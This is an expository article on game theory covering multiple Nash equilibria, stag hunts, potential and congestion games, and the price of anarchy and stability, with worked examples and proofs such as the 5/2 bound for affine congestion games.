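# Multiple Nash Equilibria and Efficiency: Why It Matters Which Equilibrium Is Played

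## How can one game have several equilibria of different value?

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and these can differ greatly in value. Two hunters, or all the depositors of a bank, can settle into an equilibrium that leaves every one of them worse off than another would, and stay there because none of them can improve matters alone. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) lists bank runs, currency attacks, asset price bubbles and the adoption of technologies that need a minimum number of users among the situations with this element. An economist who knows only that people will reach some equilibrium of such a game knows rather little about how well off they will be.

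### Games, equilibria and ways to rank them

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for the player; in laboratory games it is usually an amount of money or points. A player may choose a pure strategy, which is a single action, or a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. With mixed strategies, the payoffs are expected values.

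The definition of equilibrium comes from *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is the best available to that player against the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself, which means each player is already doing the best they can against everyone else. Most of the paper, which is less than two pages long, proves that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such point. Nash assigns to each combination the set of combinations that counter it, then applies a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set.

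The proof doesn't limit a game to one equilibrium. Nash remarked at the end that in two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any two equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, "but this need not occur in general". So in other games, we need some way to rank the equilibria.

Equilibria can be ranked by social welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs, and the efficient equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium with the highest social welfare. Pareto ranking is more demanding, since it places one equilibrium above another only if every player is better off in it. Two small games from *Congestion and Potential Games*, a set of lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara, illustrate the difference. In the typewriter game, two people get 3 each if both use the alternative machine, 1 each if both use the standard one, and nothing if they differ. Matching on either machine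 is an equilibrium, and both people prefer the alternative. In the battle of the sexes, the payoffs are 2 and 1 in one equilibrium and 1 and 2 in the other. Welfare is 3 in both, and the players disagree about which is better.

All four of these matches are strict equilibria, meaning that any player who switches alone ends up worse off. In an equilibrium that is not strict, some player could switch without ending up worse off. Players still do best by keeping to a strict equilibrium when they are slightly unsure what the others will do, and a bad equilibrium can be just as strict as a good one.

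### A problem of incentives and a problem of selection

A group can do badly in equilibrium for two different reasons. One is that the game's only equilibrium is bad, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two bank robbers held in separate cells. A prosecutor promises each of them freedom for confessing if the other stays silent. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, they are punished less than that. Yildiz (2024), in the MIT lecture *Potential Games*, gives these payoffs: 5 each if both cooperate (here, stay silent), 1 each if both defect (confess), and 6 for a lone defector and 0 for the partner. Defecting yields 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so each player defects whatever the other does, and together they get 2 when they could have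 had 10.

The stag hunt has a good equilibrium, but the players may not reach it. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about men hunting a deer. Each man knows he must stay at his post, but if he sees a hare pass within reach, he will run after it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, describes this as a story that became a game, and points out that Rousseau left much open, including how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer. Those values determine whether the hunt is a stag hunt in the modern sense.

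*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) gives a more everyday version. Two men in a rowboat want to get home across a lake to a hot dinner. If they sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, each will row whatever the other does, and cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. Each then wants to row if the other rows and to rest if the other rests, which makes the game a stag hunt.

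In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who is sure that the partner will stay silent still does better to confess. The problem is one of incentives, and solving it requires changing the payoffs. A rower who is sure that his neighbour will row, however, wants to row too. If the boat still goes in circles, the rowers have failed to settle on the better of two equilibria, which is a problem of selection rather than incentives. Game theorists call doubt about what others will do strategic uncertainty, and it can persist even when every player knows the game perfectly.

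### The stag hunt in numbers

Dal Bó and colleagues had students at Brown University play a family of stag hunts. In one of these games, each player gets 90 if both play stag and 60 if both play hare. If they choose differently, the one who plays stag gets 20 and the one who plays hare gets 65.

If the other hunter plays stag, stag yields 90 and hare yields 65, so a hunter who switches from stag to hare loses 25. If the other hunter plays hare, hare yields 60 and stag yields only 20, so a hunter who switches from hare to stag loses 40. Stag-stag and hare-hare are therefore both strict equilibria. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because the hunter playing stag would gain 40 by switching to hare, and the hunter playing hare would gain 25 by switching to stag.

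There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let *q* be the probability that the other hunter plays hare. The expected payoff from stag is then 90(1 − *q*) + 20*q*, or 90 − 70*q*, and from hare it is 65(1 − *q*) + 60*q*, or 65 − 5*q*. The two are equal when 65*q* = 25, so *q* is 5/13, about 38%. If both hunters play hare with probability 5/13 and stag with probability 8/13, neither can do better by changing. The same probability can be calculated from what a hunter loses by deviating alone, which is 25 when both play stag and 40 when both play hare. Dividing the first loss by the sum of the two gives 25/(25 + 40), or 5/13. Dal Bó and colleagues give this general formula in a slightly different arrangement.

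In the mixed equilibrium each hunter expects 820/13, or about 63, which is a little more than at hare-hare and far less than at stag-stag. The hunters choose different animals nearly half the time. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if one hunter's chance of choosing hare drops slightly below 5/13, the other does better with stag, and if it rises slightly above, the other does better with hare. For most purposes only the two pure equilibria matter, with social welfare of 180 at stag-stag and 120 at hare-hare.

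### One function for all the players

Some games have a feature that makes their equilibria much easier to study. A potential function is a single function of all players' choices that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who changes strategy alone. If φ (phi) stands for the potential and *u* for the payoff of the player who moves, the condition is

*u*(new strategy, others) − *u*(old strategy, others) = φ(new strategy, others) − φ(old strategy, others),

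and it has to hold for every player, every change of strategy and every choice by the others. A game that has such a function is a potential game. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, credit Robert Rosenthal with the first use of a potential function to study equilibria, in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley with the general treatment, in 1996.

For a small game, one can build the potential function cell by cell. Only differences in potential matter, so we can assign 0 to the stag hunt outcome where the row player plays stag and the column player plays hare. If the row player switches to hare, his payoff rises by 40, from 20 to 60, so the potential at hare-hare must be 40. If the column player instead switches to stag, her payoff rises by 25, from 65 to 90, so the potential at stag-stag must be 25. In the remaining cell, the row player plays hare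 and the column player plays stag. The row player reaches it from stag-stag by switching to hare, which lowers his payoff by 25 and gives a potential of 25 − 25 = 0. The column player reaches it from hare-hare by switching to stag, which lowers her payoff by 40 and gives 40 − 40 = 0. Both routes give the same value, so the potential function exists.

| Row player, column player | Payoffs | Social welfare | Potential |
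|---|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 90, 90 | 180 | 25 |
| stag, hare | 20, 65 | 85 | 0 |
| hare, stag | 65, 20 | 85 | 0 |
| hare, hare | 60, 60 | 120 | 40 |

Welfare is highest at stag-stag and the potential is highest at hare-hare. The two measures put the equilibria in opposite orders.

Each hunter's payoff in this game equals the potential plus a bonus that depends only on the partner's choice, which is 65 if the partner plays stag and 20 if the partner plays hare. Each hunter therefore gets 25 + 65 = 90 at stag-stag and 40 + 20 = 60 at hare-hare. A lone stag hunter gets 0 + 20 = 20, and a lone hare hunter gets 0 + 65 = 65. A hunter can't change his own bonus, so it doesn't affect his choice and isn't part of the potential. But it has a large effect on welfare, because his payoff is 45 higher when his partner plays stag instead of hare, whatever he does himself.

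Every potential game can be split this way. Yildiz writes a player's payoff as the potential plus a term that depends only on the other players' strategies. The Santa Barbara notes describe a potential game as an identical-interest game "in disguise". They start with a game in which both players always receive the same payoff, then add to one player's payoffs constants that depend only on the other player's choice. The resulting game looks nothing like the first but has exactly the same equilibria.

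Not all games have a potential, but the prisoner's dilemma does. With Yildiz's payoffs, the potential is 0 if both players cooperate, 1 if one defects and 2 if both do, so it rises toward the outcome that is worst for the pair. The test for a potential is to move around four cells of the payoff table, changing one player's strategy at a time, and add up the gains and losses of whoever moves. In a potential game the sum is zero for every such loop, because the potential ends where it began. For the stag hunt, starting from stag-stag, the sum is −25 + 40 − 40 + 25 = 0, and it is also zero in every other symmetric game with two players and two actions. But if one player's payoff from mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 1 to 2, the sum becomes 1 and the game no longer has an exact potential.

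That altered dilemma still has an ordinal potential, a function that goes up whenever the deviating player gains, though not necessarily by the same amount. Ordinal potentials are much more common than exact ones. Yildiz's example is Cournot competition, in which firms with the same constant unit cost choose how much to produce, and their total output determines a common price. It has an ordinal potential for quite general demand curves, but an exact one only if demand is linear.

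### Peaks of the potential

In a potential game, an outcome with the highest potential is always a pure Nash equilibrium. If a player could gain by changing strategy alone, the potential would rise by the amount of that gain, which is impossible when it is already at its highest. The potential always has a highest value in a finite game, so every finite potential game has at least one equilibrium in pure strategies. Nash's theorem guarantees only that a finite game has an equilibrium, which may be mixed.

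An equilibrium need not maximize the potential. An outcome is an equilibrium if no player can raise the potential by changing strategy alone, and this can be true well below the maximum. One of the common-payoff games in the UC Santa Barbara notes, with three strategies for each player, has an equilibrium at its highest payoff, 9, and another worth only 4. From the second equilibrium, one player alone can reach payoffs of −1 or 3, and the other can reach 1 or 2, so both would have to move to get to 9. Even players with no conflict of interest can therefore be stuck in a bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the equilibrium with the lower potential is stag-stag, at 25. Moving between it and hare-hare one player at a time leads through a mismatch with a potential of 0.

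Suppose players take turns, in any order, and each makes a change that raises his or her own payoff. Every such change raises the potential, so the players can never return to an outcome they have left. In a finite game, the process must therefore stop after fewer steps than there are outcomes. It stops only when no player can gain by changing strategy alone, which means the players have reached a pure equilibrium. This argument requires only an ordinal potential.

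The potential guarantees that the two hunters reach an equilibrium, but when one starts with stag and the other with hare, the order of moves decides which equilibrium they reach. If the hunter playing stag moves first, he switches to hare and they end at hare-hare with 60 each. If the hunter playing hare moves first, she switches to stag and they end at stag-stag with 90 each.

The players also have to move one at a time. If both hunters react at once to a mismatch, the one playing stag switches to hare while the other switches to stag, and they can keep swapping forever. The definition of the potential covers only changes by a single player, so it doesn't rule out cycles in which both players change at once.

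### Congestion games and the change of sign

Potentials first came up in the study of congestion games, in which players choose resources whose cost depends on how many players use them. For example, the resources might be roads, and a player's strategy might be a route made up of several roads. The cost of a road may depend on which road it is and on the number of drivers, but not on who the drivers are. A player's total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources he or she uses.

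Rosenthal found that every congestion game has a potential, and that one can write it down directly. If *n* players use resource *r*, and *c*(*k*) is the cost of that resource to each user when there are *k* of them, the resource contributes

*c*(1) + *c*(2) + … + *c*(*n*)

and the potential is the total of these contributions over all resources. To see why the formula works, picture a driver who leaves a road with *n* users. The last term, *c*(*n*), drops out of the sum for that road, and *c*(*n*) is precisely what the driver was paying. If she joins a road that had *m* users, the sum for that road grows by *c*(*m* + 1), which is precisely what she will now pay. The change in the potential equals the change in her own cost. Roads that belong to both her old and her new route have as many users as before, so their sums stay put.

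Because the players now want to minimise their costs, each improving change lowers the potential. The potential therefore falls along every improvement path, and the outcome that minimises it must be an equilibrium. Nothing else changes, since putting a minus sign in front of every cost turns it into a payoff.

For example, four drivers each choose between a narrow road and a wide one. The narrow road takes 10 minutes times the number of drivers on it, so two drivers need 20 minutes each and three need 30. The wide road takes 25 minutes however many use it.

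| Drivers on the narrow road | Total minutes, all drivers | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | 115 | 85 |
| 4 | 160 | 100 |

The potential is lowest with two drivers on each road. This is an equilibrium because a driver who left the narrow road would go from 20 minutes to 25, and one who left the wide road would go from 25 to 30. Total time is 90 minutes whichever two drivers take the narrow road, but it would be 85 with only one driver there. Rosenthal's sum counts 10 minutes for the first driver on the narrow road and 20 for the second, although both spend 20. The potential therefore leaves out the delay that the second driver causes the first, just as it left out the partner's bonus in the stag hunt. Even the efficient equilibrium is worse than the best possible outcome. The price of anarchy, which is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided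 by the lowest possible cost, is 90/85.

Every congestion game is a potential game, and Monderer and Shapley showed that every finite potential game is equivalent to some congestion game, so the theory applies to more than traffic. Yildiz, who states it in payoffs instead of costs, includes the case where players choose between joining an activity and staying out, and joining becomes more attractive as others join. The stag hunt is an example if we treat the advantage of stag over hare as the payoff from joining. That payoff is 20 − 60 = −40 for a lone stag hunter and 90 − 65 = 25 when there are two. Rosenthal's sum is then 0 with no stag hunters, −40 with one, and −40 + 25 = −15 with two. Adding 40 to each gives the familiar potential values of 40, 0 and 25.

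### The minimum-effort game

The stag hunt has two pure equilibria. In the minimum-effort game there are as many as there are levels of effort. Each player in a group picks an effort, and each receives the lowest effort in the group minus the cost of his or her own:

payoff = min(*e*) − *c* × own effort,

where min(*e*) is the lowest of all the efforts and *c*, the cost of a unit of effort, lies between 0 and 1. As Goeree and Holt explain, payoffs of this form arise in joint production when the inputs are perfect complements, so that the smallest input limits what the group can make. A meeting that cannot start until the last person arrives has much the same structure.

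Suppose everyone has chosen the same effort. A player who adds one unit loses *c* without raising the minimum, which depends on the others' effort. A player who removes one unit saves *c* but lowers the minimum by 1, for a net loss of 1 − *c*. Because *c* is between 0 and 1, both changes lower the player's payoff, and larger changes lower it proportionally. Every common effort level is therefore a strict equilibrium. There are no other equilibria in pure strategies, because if efforts differ, anyone above the minimum gains by cutting back to it.

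When all players choose the same effort *e*, each earns (1 − *c*) × *e*, so each equilibrium Pareto-dominates those with lower effort. With efforts from 1 to 7 and a cost of one half per unit of effort, each player earns 3.5 in the highest equilibrium and 0.5 in the lowest. Each one-unit increase in common effort raises payoffs by the same amount, and a player who deviates alone by a given amount loses the same at every equilibrium. With two players and only two effort levels, the game is a stag hunt, where high effort corresponds to hunting stag.

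The argument holds for any group size and any effort cost *c* between 0 and 1. Two players with a cost of 0.1 have the same pure equilibria as a hundred players with a cost of 0.9. Goeree and Holt consider it reasonable to expect high effort when the cost is low and the group is small, but the set of Nash equilibria does not support this expectation, since it is the same whether or not these conditions hold. However, the minimum-effort game has a potential function, and the effort level that maximizes it depends on both group size and cost.

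## How much worse can the worst equilibrium be than the best?

In the minimum-effort game with efforts from 1 to 7 and a cost of one half per unit, each player earns seven times as much in the best equilibrium as in the worst. In the stag hunt, the ratio is 1.5. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have studied such ratios for whole families of games, usually with costs in place of payoffs. In some families the ratio stays small however many players there are, and in others it can be arbitrarily large.

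### Two ratios

The price of anarchy compares the cost of the worst equilibrium with the lowest possible cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed it in *Worst-case Equilibria* as a measure of what a shared system such as the Internet loses when nobody coordinates its users. They called it the coordination ratio, and Papadimitriou introduced the present name in 2001. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou chose the worst because they wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination at all, and reaching the best equilibrium may already require some.

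In their simplest example, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links, and the social cost is the load on the busier link. Most later work uses the sum of the players' costs instead. If the users take different links, the busier link carries 1, and neither user wants to move. It is also an equilibrium for each user to choose a link by tossing a coin. They then choose the same link half the time, so the expected load on the busier link is 1.5. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links no equilibrium is worse than 3/2 times the optimum, however many users there are and however much traffic each one sends.

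The price of stability is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, first presented in 2004 by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, describes a network protocol designer who can propose a solution to all the users but can't stop any of them from defecting. The designer should therefore propose the best equilibrium, because it is the lowest-cost solution from which no user gains by defecting alone.

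Dividing the price of anarchy by the price of stability gives the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the best equilibrium's cost. Someone who could choose the equilibrium but not change the game could cut costs by at most this factor. If the price of stability is above 1, some loss remains even in the best equilibrium. In the example of four drivers choosing between a narrow and a wide road, this is the only loss, since every pure equilibrium puts two drivers on each road and both ratios are 90/85. For games stated in payoffs, we can invert the fractions, which gives the stag hunt a price of anarchy of 1.5 and a price of stability of 1.

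The ratio between total payoffs in two equilibria is meaningful only if a payoff of zero has a definite meaning. Adding 100 to every payoff in the stag hunt doesn't change anyone's incentives, and stag-stag is still worth 60 more in total than hare-hare, but the ratio falls from 180/120, or 1.5, to 380/320, or about 1.19. For this reason, Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, tie these measures to applications where payoffs or costs measure something concrete, such as money or delay.

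### Ten players and two links

Anshelevich and colleagues use a small network to show how far apart the two ratios can be. Suppose ten players need to connect the same two points, and each can use a link priced at 10 or a link priced at 1. The users of a link split its price equally.

If all ten players use the cheap link, each pays 0.10, and a player who switched would pay the expensive link's full cost of 10. If all ten use the expensive link, each pays 1, and a player who switched would still pay 1 for the cheap link. Nobody gains by switching in either case, so both outcomes are equilibria. The total cost is 1 or 10, depending only on which equilibrium is played. Since 1 is the lowest possible total, the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 10.

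The game is a congestion game in which each user of a resource pays less when more users share it. In Rosenthal's formula, a link with price *p* and *n* users adds *p*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) to the potential. For ten users, the sum in brackets is about 2.93.

| Players on the expensive link | Each pays there | Each pays on the cheap link | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | – | 10 | 29.29 |
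| 9 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 11 | 29.29 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 11 | 25.12 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.11 | 11 | 12.83 |
| 0 | – | 0.10 | 1 | 2.93 |

Because these are costs, lower potential is better, and the efficient equilibrium has the lower potential. Potential and welfare therefore rank the two equilibria the same way here, unlike in the stag hunt.

The bad equilibrium is not strict, because a player who switches alone to the cheap link still pays 1. Roughgarden and Tardos remove the tie by making the cheap link slightly more expensive. If it costs 1.05, for example, a player who switches alone pays 1.05 instead of 1, so the bad equilibrium becomes strict, and the price of anarchy is still about 9.5. But two players who switched together would pay only about 0.53 each. This is why theorists also study strong equilibria, in which no group of players can all gain by changing strategies together.

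With *k* players and prices of *k* and 1, the price of anarchy is *k*. It can't be higher in any network where players split costs equally. In an equilibrium, no player pays more than he would by switching to his route in the cheapest network. Even paying for that route alone would cost him at most the price of the whole network. All *k* players together therefore pay at most *k* times that network's price.

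Equal splitting can also make every equilibrium inefficient. In another example from Anshelevich and colleagues, ten players can share a path priced at just over 1, or each can take their own private path, priced at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. If all ten share, each pays slightly more than 1/10, so the player with the cheapest private path leaves. The remaining nine now pay slightly more than 1/9 each, and the next player leaves. This continues until everyone is on a private path, at a total cost of 2.93. This is the only equilibrium, so both ratios are close to 2.93. It follows from the potential that the price of stability is never higher than this for ten players who split costs equally, though a planner might improve on it with a different rule for dividing costs.

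### Pigou's two roads

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described the classic case of inefficiency without a selection problem. *Lecture 14* of an MIT course on networks (Wolitzky, 2022) works through a modern version. A very large number of drivers, each too small to affect traffic alone, choose between two roads. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it.

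The congestible road takes less than an hour as long as anyone is on the slow road, so in equilibrium everybody uses the congestible road and spends an hour on it. If only a fraction *x* used it, the average time would be *x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 hours, which is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. The average time in equilibrium is therefore 4/3 of the optimum. Compared with the optimum, the equilibrium takes half the drivers thirty minutes longer and saves the others no time. Each driver who takes the congestible road slows down everyone else on it, but has no reason to take that delay into account.

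These drivers have no better equilibrium available. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden 2007) proves that in any network with a continuum of drivers, all equilibria have the same total travel time if travel times on each road are continuous and never fall as traffic grows. The proof uses the potential, which is now an integral instead of Rosenthal's sum. Because travel times never fall as traffic grows, this integral is convex, or bowl-shaped, and every equilibrium is at the bottom of the bowl. In the cost-sharing game, the cost to each user falls as others join, so the potential can have two separate low points.

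The price of anarchy can still be large, and selecting a different equilibrium can't reduce this loss. If travel times are affine, which means they have the form *ax* + *b* with *a* and *b* at least zero, the worst possible ratio in any network is 4/3. But if the congestible road takes *x*¹⁰ hours instead of *x*, the ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

With finitely many drivers, it again matters which equilibrium is played, but only slightly. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, gives a version of Pigou's example in which, with ten drivers, one road always takes 10 minutes and a second takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If all ten take the second road, they spend 100 minutes in total. If one of them takes the first road instead, the total is 9 · 9 + 10 = 91 minutes. This is also an equilibrium, because that driver would still need 10 minutes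 if he switched back. The optimum is 75 minutes, with five drivers on each road. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3 and the price of stability is about 1.21, so the worst equilibrium takes 100/91 times as long as the best. With *n* drivers and a first road that always takes *n* minutes, the two equilibria take *n*² and *n*² − *n* + 1 minutes in total, so the relative difference disappears as *n* grows.

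### The 5/2 bound

In other networks with affine costs and a finite number of players, it can matter much more which equilibrium is played. *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005) gives an example with four players and three places, U, V and W. One player travels from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V. The roads from V to U and from W to U are free. On each of the other four roads, the cost to each user equals the number of users.

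If everyone goes directly, each player has a road to themselves and the total cost is 4. This is optimal, and it is an equilibrium. If everyone instead detours through the third place, the roads from U to V and from U to W carry two players each, and the roads between V and W carry one in each direction. The two players who start at U then have a cost of 2 + 1 = 3 each, and the other two have a cost of 0 + 2 = 2 each, for a total of 10. A player from U who switched to the direct road would be its third user, so their cost would still be 3. A player travelling between V and W who switched would be the direct road's second user, so their cost would still be 2. The detours are therefore also an equilibrium, with 5/2 times the total cost of the direct routes.

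No congestion game with affine costs can do worse. Awerbuch and colleagues proved this in 2005, and George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias did so independently. Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) arranges the proof so that its assumptions are easy to see.

Let *s* be any pure equilibrium and *o* an outcome with the lowest total cost. Write *C* for total cost and *C*ᵢ for the cost to player *i*. Suppose player *i* alone switches from his strategy in *s* to his strategy in *o*. We can write the resulting outcome as (*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ), where *s*₋ᵢ stands for the others' strategies in *s*. Because *s* is an equilibrium, the switch doesn't lower his cost. Adding up this fact over all players gives

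(1) *C*(*s*) = Σ *C*ᵢ(*s*) ≤ Σ *C*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).

Next, consider one resource, with a cost per user of *a* times the number of users plus *b*. Let *x* be the number of its users in *s* and *y* the number in *o*. In the sum on the right of (1), exactly *y* players pay for this resource, and each of them finds at most *x* + 1 users there, himself included. Hence

(2) Σ *C*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≤ Σ [*a*(*x* + 1) + *b*] · *y*,

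where the sum on the right runs over all the resources.

The product of *y* and *x* + 1 mixes the two outcomes. To separate them, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used an inequality that holds for all whole numbers *x* and *y* from zero up:

(3) *y*(*x* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*x*².

Multiplying by 3 and moving everything to one side turns this into 5*y*² + *x*² − 3*xy* − 3*y* ≥ 0. For *y* = 0, the left side is *x*². For *y* = 1, it is (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), which is negative only when *x* is strictly between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers. For *y* ≥ 2, it is smallest at *x* = 3*y*/2, where it equals *y*(11*y*/4 − 3), which is positive.

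Applying (3) to each resource in (2), and noting that *by* is at most (5/3)*by* + (1/3)*bx*, we get

(4) Σ *C*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≤ (5/3) Σ (*ay* + *b*)*y* + (1/3) Σ (*ax* + *b*)*x* = (5/3)*C*(*o*) + (1/3)*C*(*s*).

Together, (1) and (4) say that *C*(*s*) ≤ (5/3)*C*(*o*) + (1/3)*C*(*s*). Subtracting (1/3)*C*(*s*) from both sides and multiplying by 3/2 gives

(5) *C*(*s*) ≤ (5/2)*C*(*o*).

A game reaches 5/2 exactly only if every step holds with equality. Equality in (1) means each player is indifferent between his equilibrium strategy and his optimal one, as all four players are in the triangle. So if any player's strategy in a strict equilibrium differs from his optimal one, the ratio must be below 5/2.

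The bound also assumes that all players send the same amount of traffic. Awerbuch and colleagues showed that if the amounts can differ, the worst ratio with affine costs rises to about 2.618. With polynomial costs of higher degree, the worst ratio grows very fast with the degree but still doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### Bounding the loss without predicting the equilibrium

The proof uses the assumption of equilibrium only in step (1). Steps (2) to (4) hold for any outcome *s* at all. Roughgarden calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two outcomes *s* and *o*,

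Σ *C*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≤ λ*C*(*o*) + μ*C*(*s*).

If λ is positive and μ is below 1, the same algebra gives a price of anarchy of at most λ/(1 − μ). Affine congestion games are (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The argument that *k* players who split costs equally pay at most *k* times the optimum is also a smoothness argument, with λ = *k* and μ = 0.

Step (1) requires only that no player would have done better by switching to one particular strategy that doesn't depend on what the others are doing. Much weaker conditions than pure equilibrium guarantee this on average. In a mixed equilibrium, it holds for expected costs. It also holds in a correlated equilibrium, where a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately recommends a strategy to each player, and each player does best to follow the recommendation. It even holds in a coarse correlated equilibrium, where players need only prefer following the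 mediator to committing to a fixed strategy before they hear the recommendation. Taking expectations in steps (1) to (5) proves the same bound for all these cases.

The same reasoning covers players who never reach an equilibrium. A player has no regret if, over many rounds, no fixed strategy would have given a lower average cost against the others' actual play. Several simple learning procedures bring average regret toward zero in any game. Roughgarden shows that if every player's average regret goes to zero, the average cost of play in an affine congestion game ends up at most 5/2 times the optimum, even if the players cycle forever.

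In one of his examples, four players each choose one of six resources, and the cost to each user of a resource is its number of users. In every pure equilibrium, the players choose different resources, so each has a cost of 1. In one of the mixed equilibria, each player picks a resource uniformly at random and has an expected cost of 1 + 3/6, or 1.5. The average cost is also 1.5 when play follows a regular cycle in which two players always share a resource. A player who spotted the pattern could do better, but no player could do better by always choosing the same resource, so nobody has regret. Allowing more kinds of behaviour raises the worst-case cost of this game, but the guarantee of 5/2 holds for all of them.

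A similar bound holds when players are only approximately at equilibrium. Suppose each player's cost is at most 1 + ε times the lowest cost he could get by deviating. The same steps then give a bound of 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) for any ε below 2. If players accept costs up to 10% higher than necessary, for example, the ratio is at most about 2.9.

An analyst with such a bound doesn't have to know which equilibrium the players will reach, or whether they will reach one. Because the bound is this general, it can't be used to predict where below it the total will fall. In the triangle, it allows any total between 4 and 10, the entire range between the two equilibria.

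Some games have better bounds than a smoothness argument can prove. When each player picks one of several parallel links with affine costs, and every player can use every link, the worst ratio for pure equilibria is 4/3. Some mixed equilibria of these games have a higher ratio, and a smoothness argument covers those too, so it cannot prove the 4/3 bound.

### Networks that the players build themselves

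Smoothness fails in network creation games, where each player is a node in a network and decides which links to buy. A player's cost is the price of these links plus a measure of distance to the other players, and it is infinite if the network is disconnected. If one player switches to the links he would buy in the optimal network while everyone else keeps their old ones, the network may become disconnected. The sum on the left of the smoothness condition is then infinite, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the condition.

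In the max-distance version, each player pays for their links plus the distance to the farthest player. Researchers already knew that the price of anarchy has a constant ceiling when links are expensive enough, and that in general it grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of players *n*. *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game is not constant* (Schlegel, September 2026) proves that the price of anarchy has no constant ceiling when the link price is 1. For infinitely many values of *n*, it is at least 2 raised to the power √(log₂ *n*), apart from a smaller correction in the exponent. This matches the known upper bound up to a constant factor in the exponent. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the results and proofs, and Schlegel verified them.

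The construction starts from a known family of networks whose points are words. Two words with no symbol in common are the maximum distance apart. Schlegel makes two linked copies of such a network and puts an extra player in the middle of every link. Each extra player buys the half-links on both sides, and the original players buy nothing. Every player is then the same distance *R* from the player farthest from them.

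The alphabet is so large that whatever links a player buys, some other player shares no symbol with him or with any of his new neighbours, and so stays far away. An original player who buys one link pays 1 and reduces his greatest distance by at most 1, so he doesn't gain. The players in the middle can't gain either. The network is therefore an equilibrium, and its cost is more than *R*/3 times the optimum.

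The comparison is with a star, in which everyone connects to one central player. At a link price of 1, the star is an equilibrium. An outer player who buys his link to the centre has a cost of 1 for the link and 2 for distance, and could reduce the distance to 1 only by linking to everybody. The price of stability is therefore 1, and the growing ratio comes entirely from the gap between good and bad equilibria.

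However, the gap grows slowly. Schlegel's formulas give a ratio of about 3.3 for the smallest network in the sequence, which has 59,280 players, and about 6 for the next, which has about 120 million. The bad equilibria are also not strict, because an original player can buy a link at a price of 1 that shortens his greatest distance by exactly 1, leaving his cost unchanged. At any lower price, he would gain from buying it. Schlegel leaves open whether the ratio can also grow without limit at other link prices, or in the better-known version of the game, where players pay for the sum of their distances.

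### How likely is the bad equilibrium, and how typical the bad game?

The price of anarchy does not depend on how likely players are to reach the worst equilibrium. In the two-link game with prices of 10 and 1, suppose each of the ten players picks a link by tossing a coin, and they then take turns switching links whenever that lowers their own cost. Unless all ten start on the expensive link, everyone there gains by moving to the cheap one, and nobody gains by moving the other way. Only one of the 1,024 equally likely starting points therefore leads to the bad equilibrium. Two stag hunters who start with coin tosses and then take turns improving their own payoffs, in random order, end at hare-hare half the time, yet the price of anarchy is only 1.5 in the stag hunt, compared with 10 in the two-link game.

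These odds depend on how players are assumed to start and move. Roughgarden and Tardos mention analyzing a "typical" equilibrium as a third approach, besides analyzing the worst or the best. They add that a typical equilibrium is notoriously hard to define usefully, and that as of 2007 nobody had successfully applied this approach to inefficiency.

A bound for a family of games has to cover the worst game in the family. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of the Price of Anarchy*, point out that the worst traffic networks usually depend on finely tuned traffic and costs. Pigou's example is one of them. With half as many drivers, everyone takes the congestible road both in equilibrium and at the optimum, so the ratio is 1. With ten times as many, most drivers have to use the slow road in either case, and the ratio is 10/9.75, or about 1.03.

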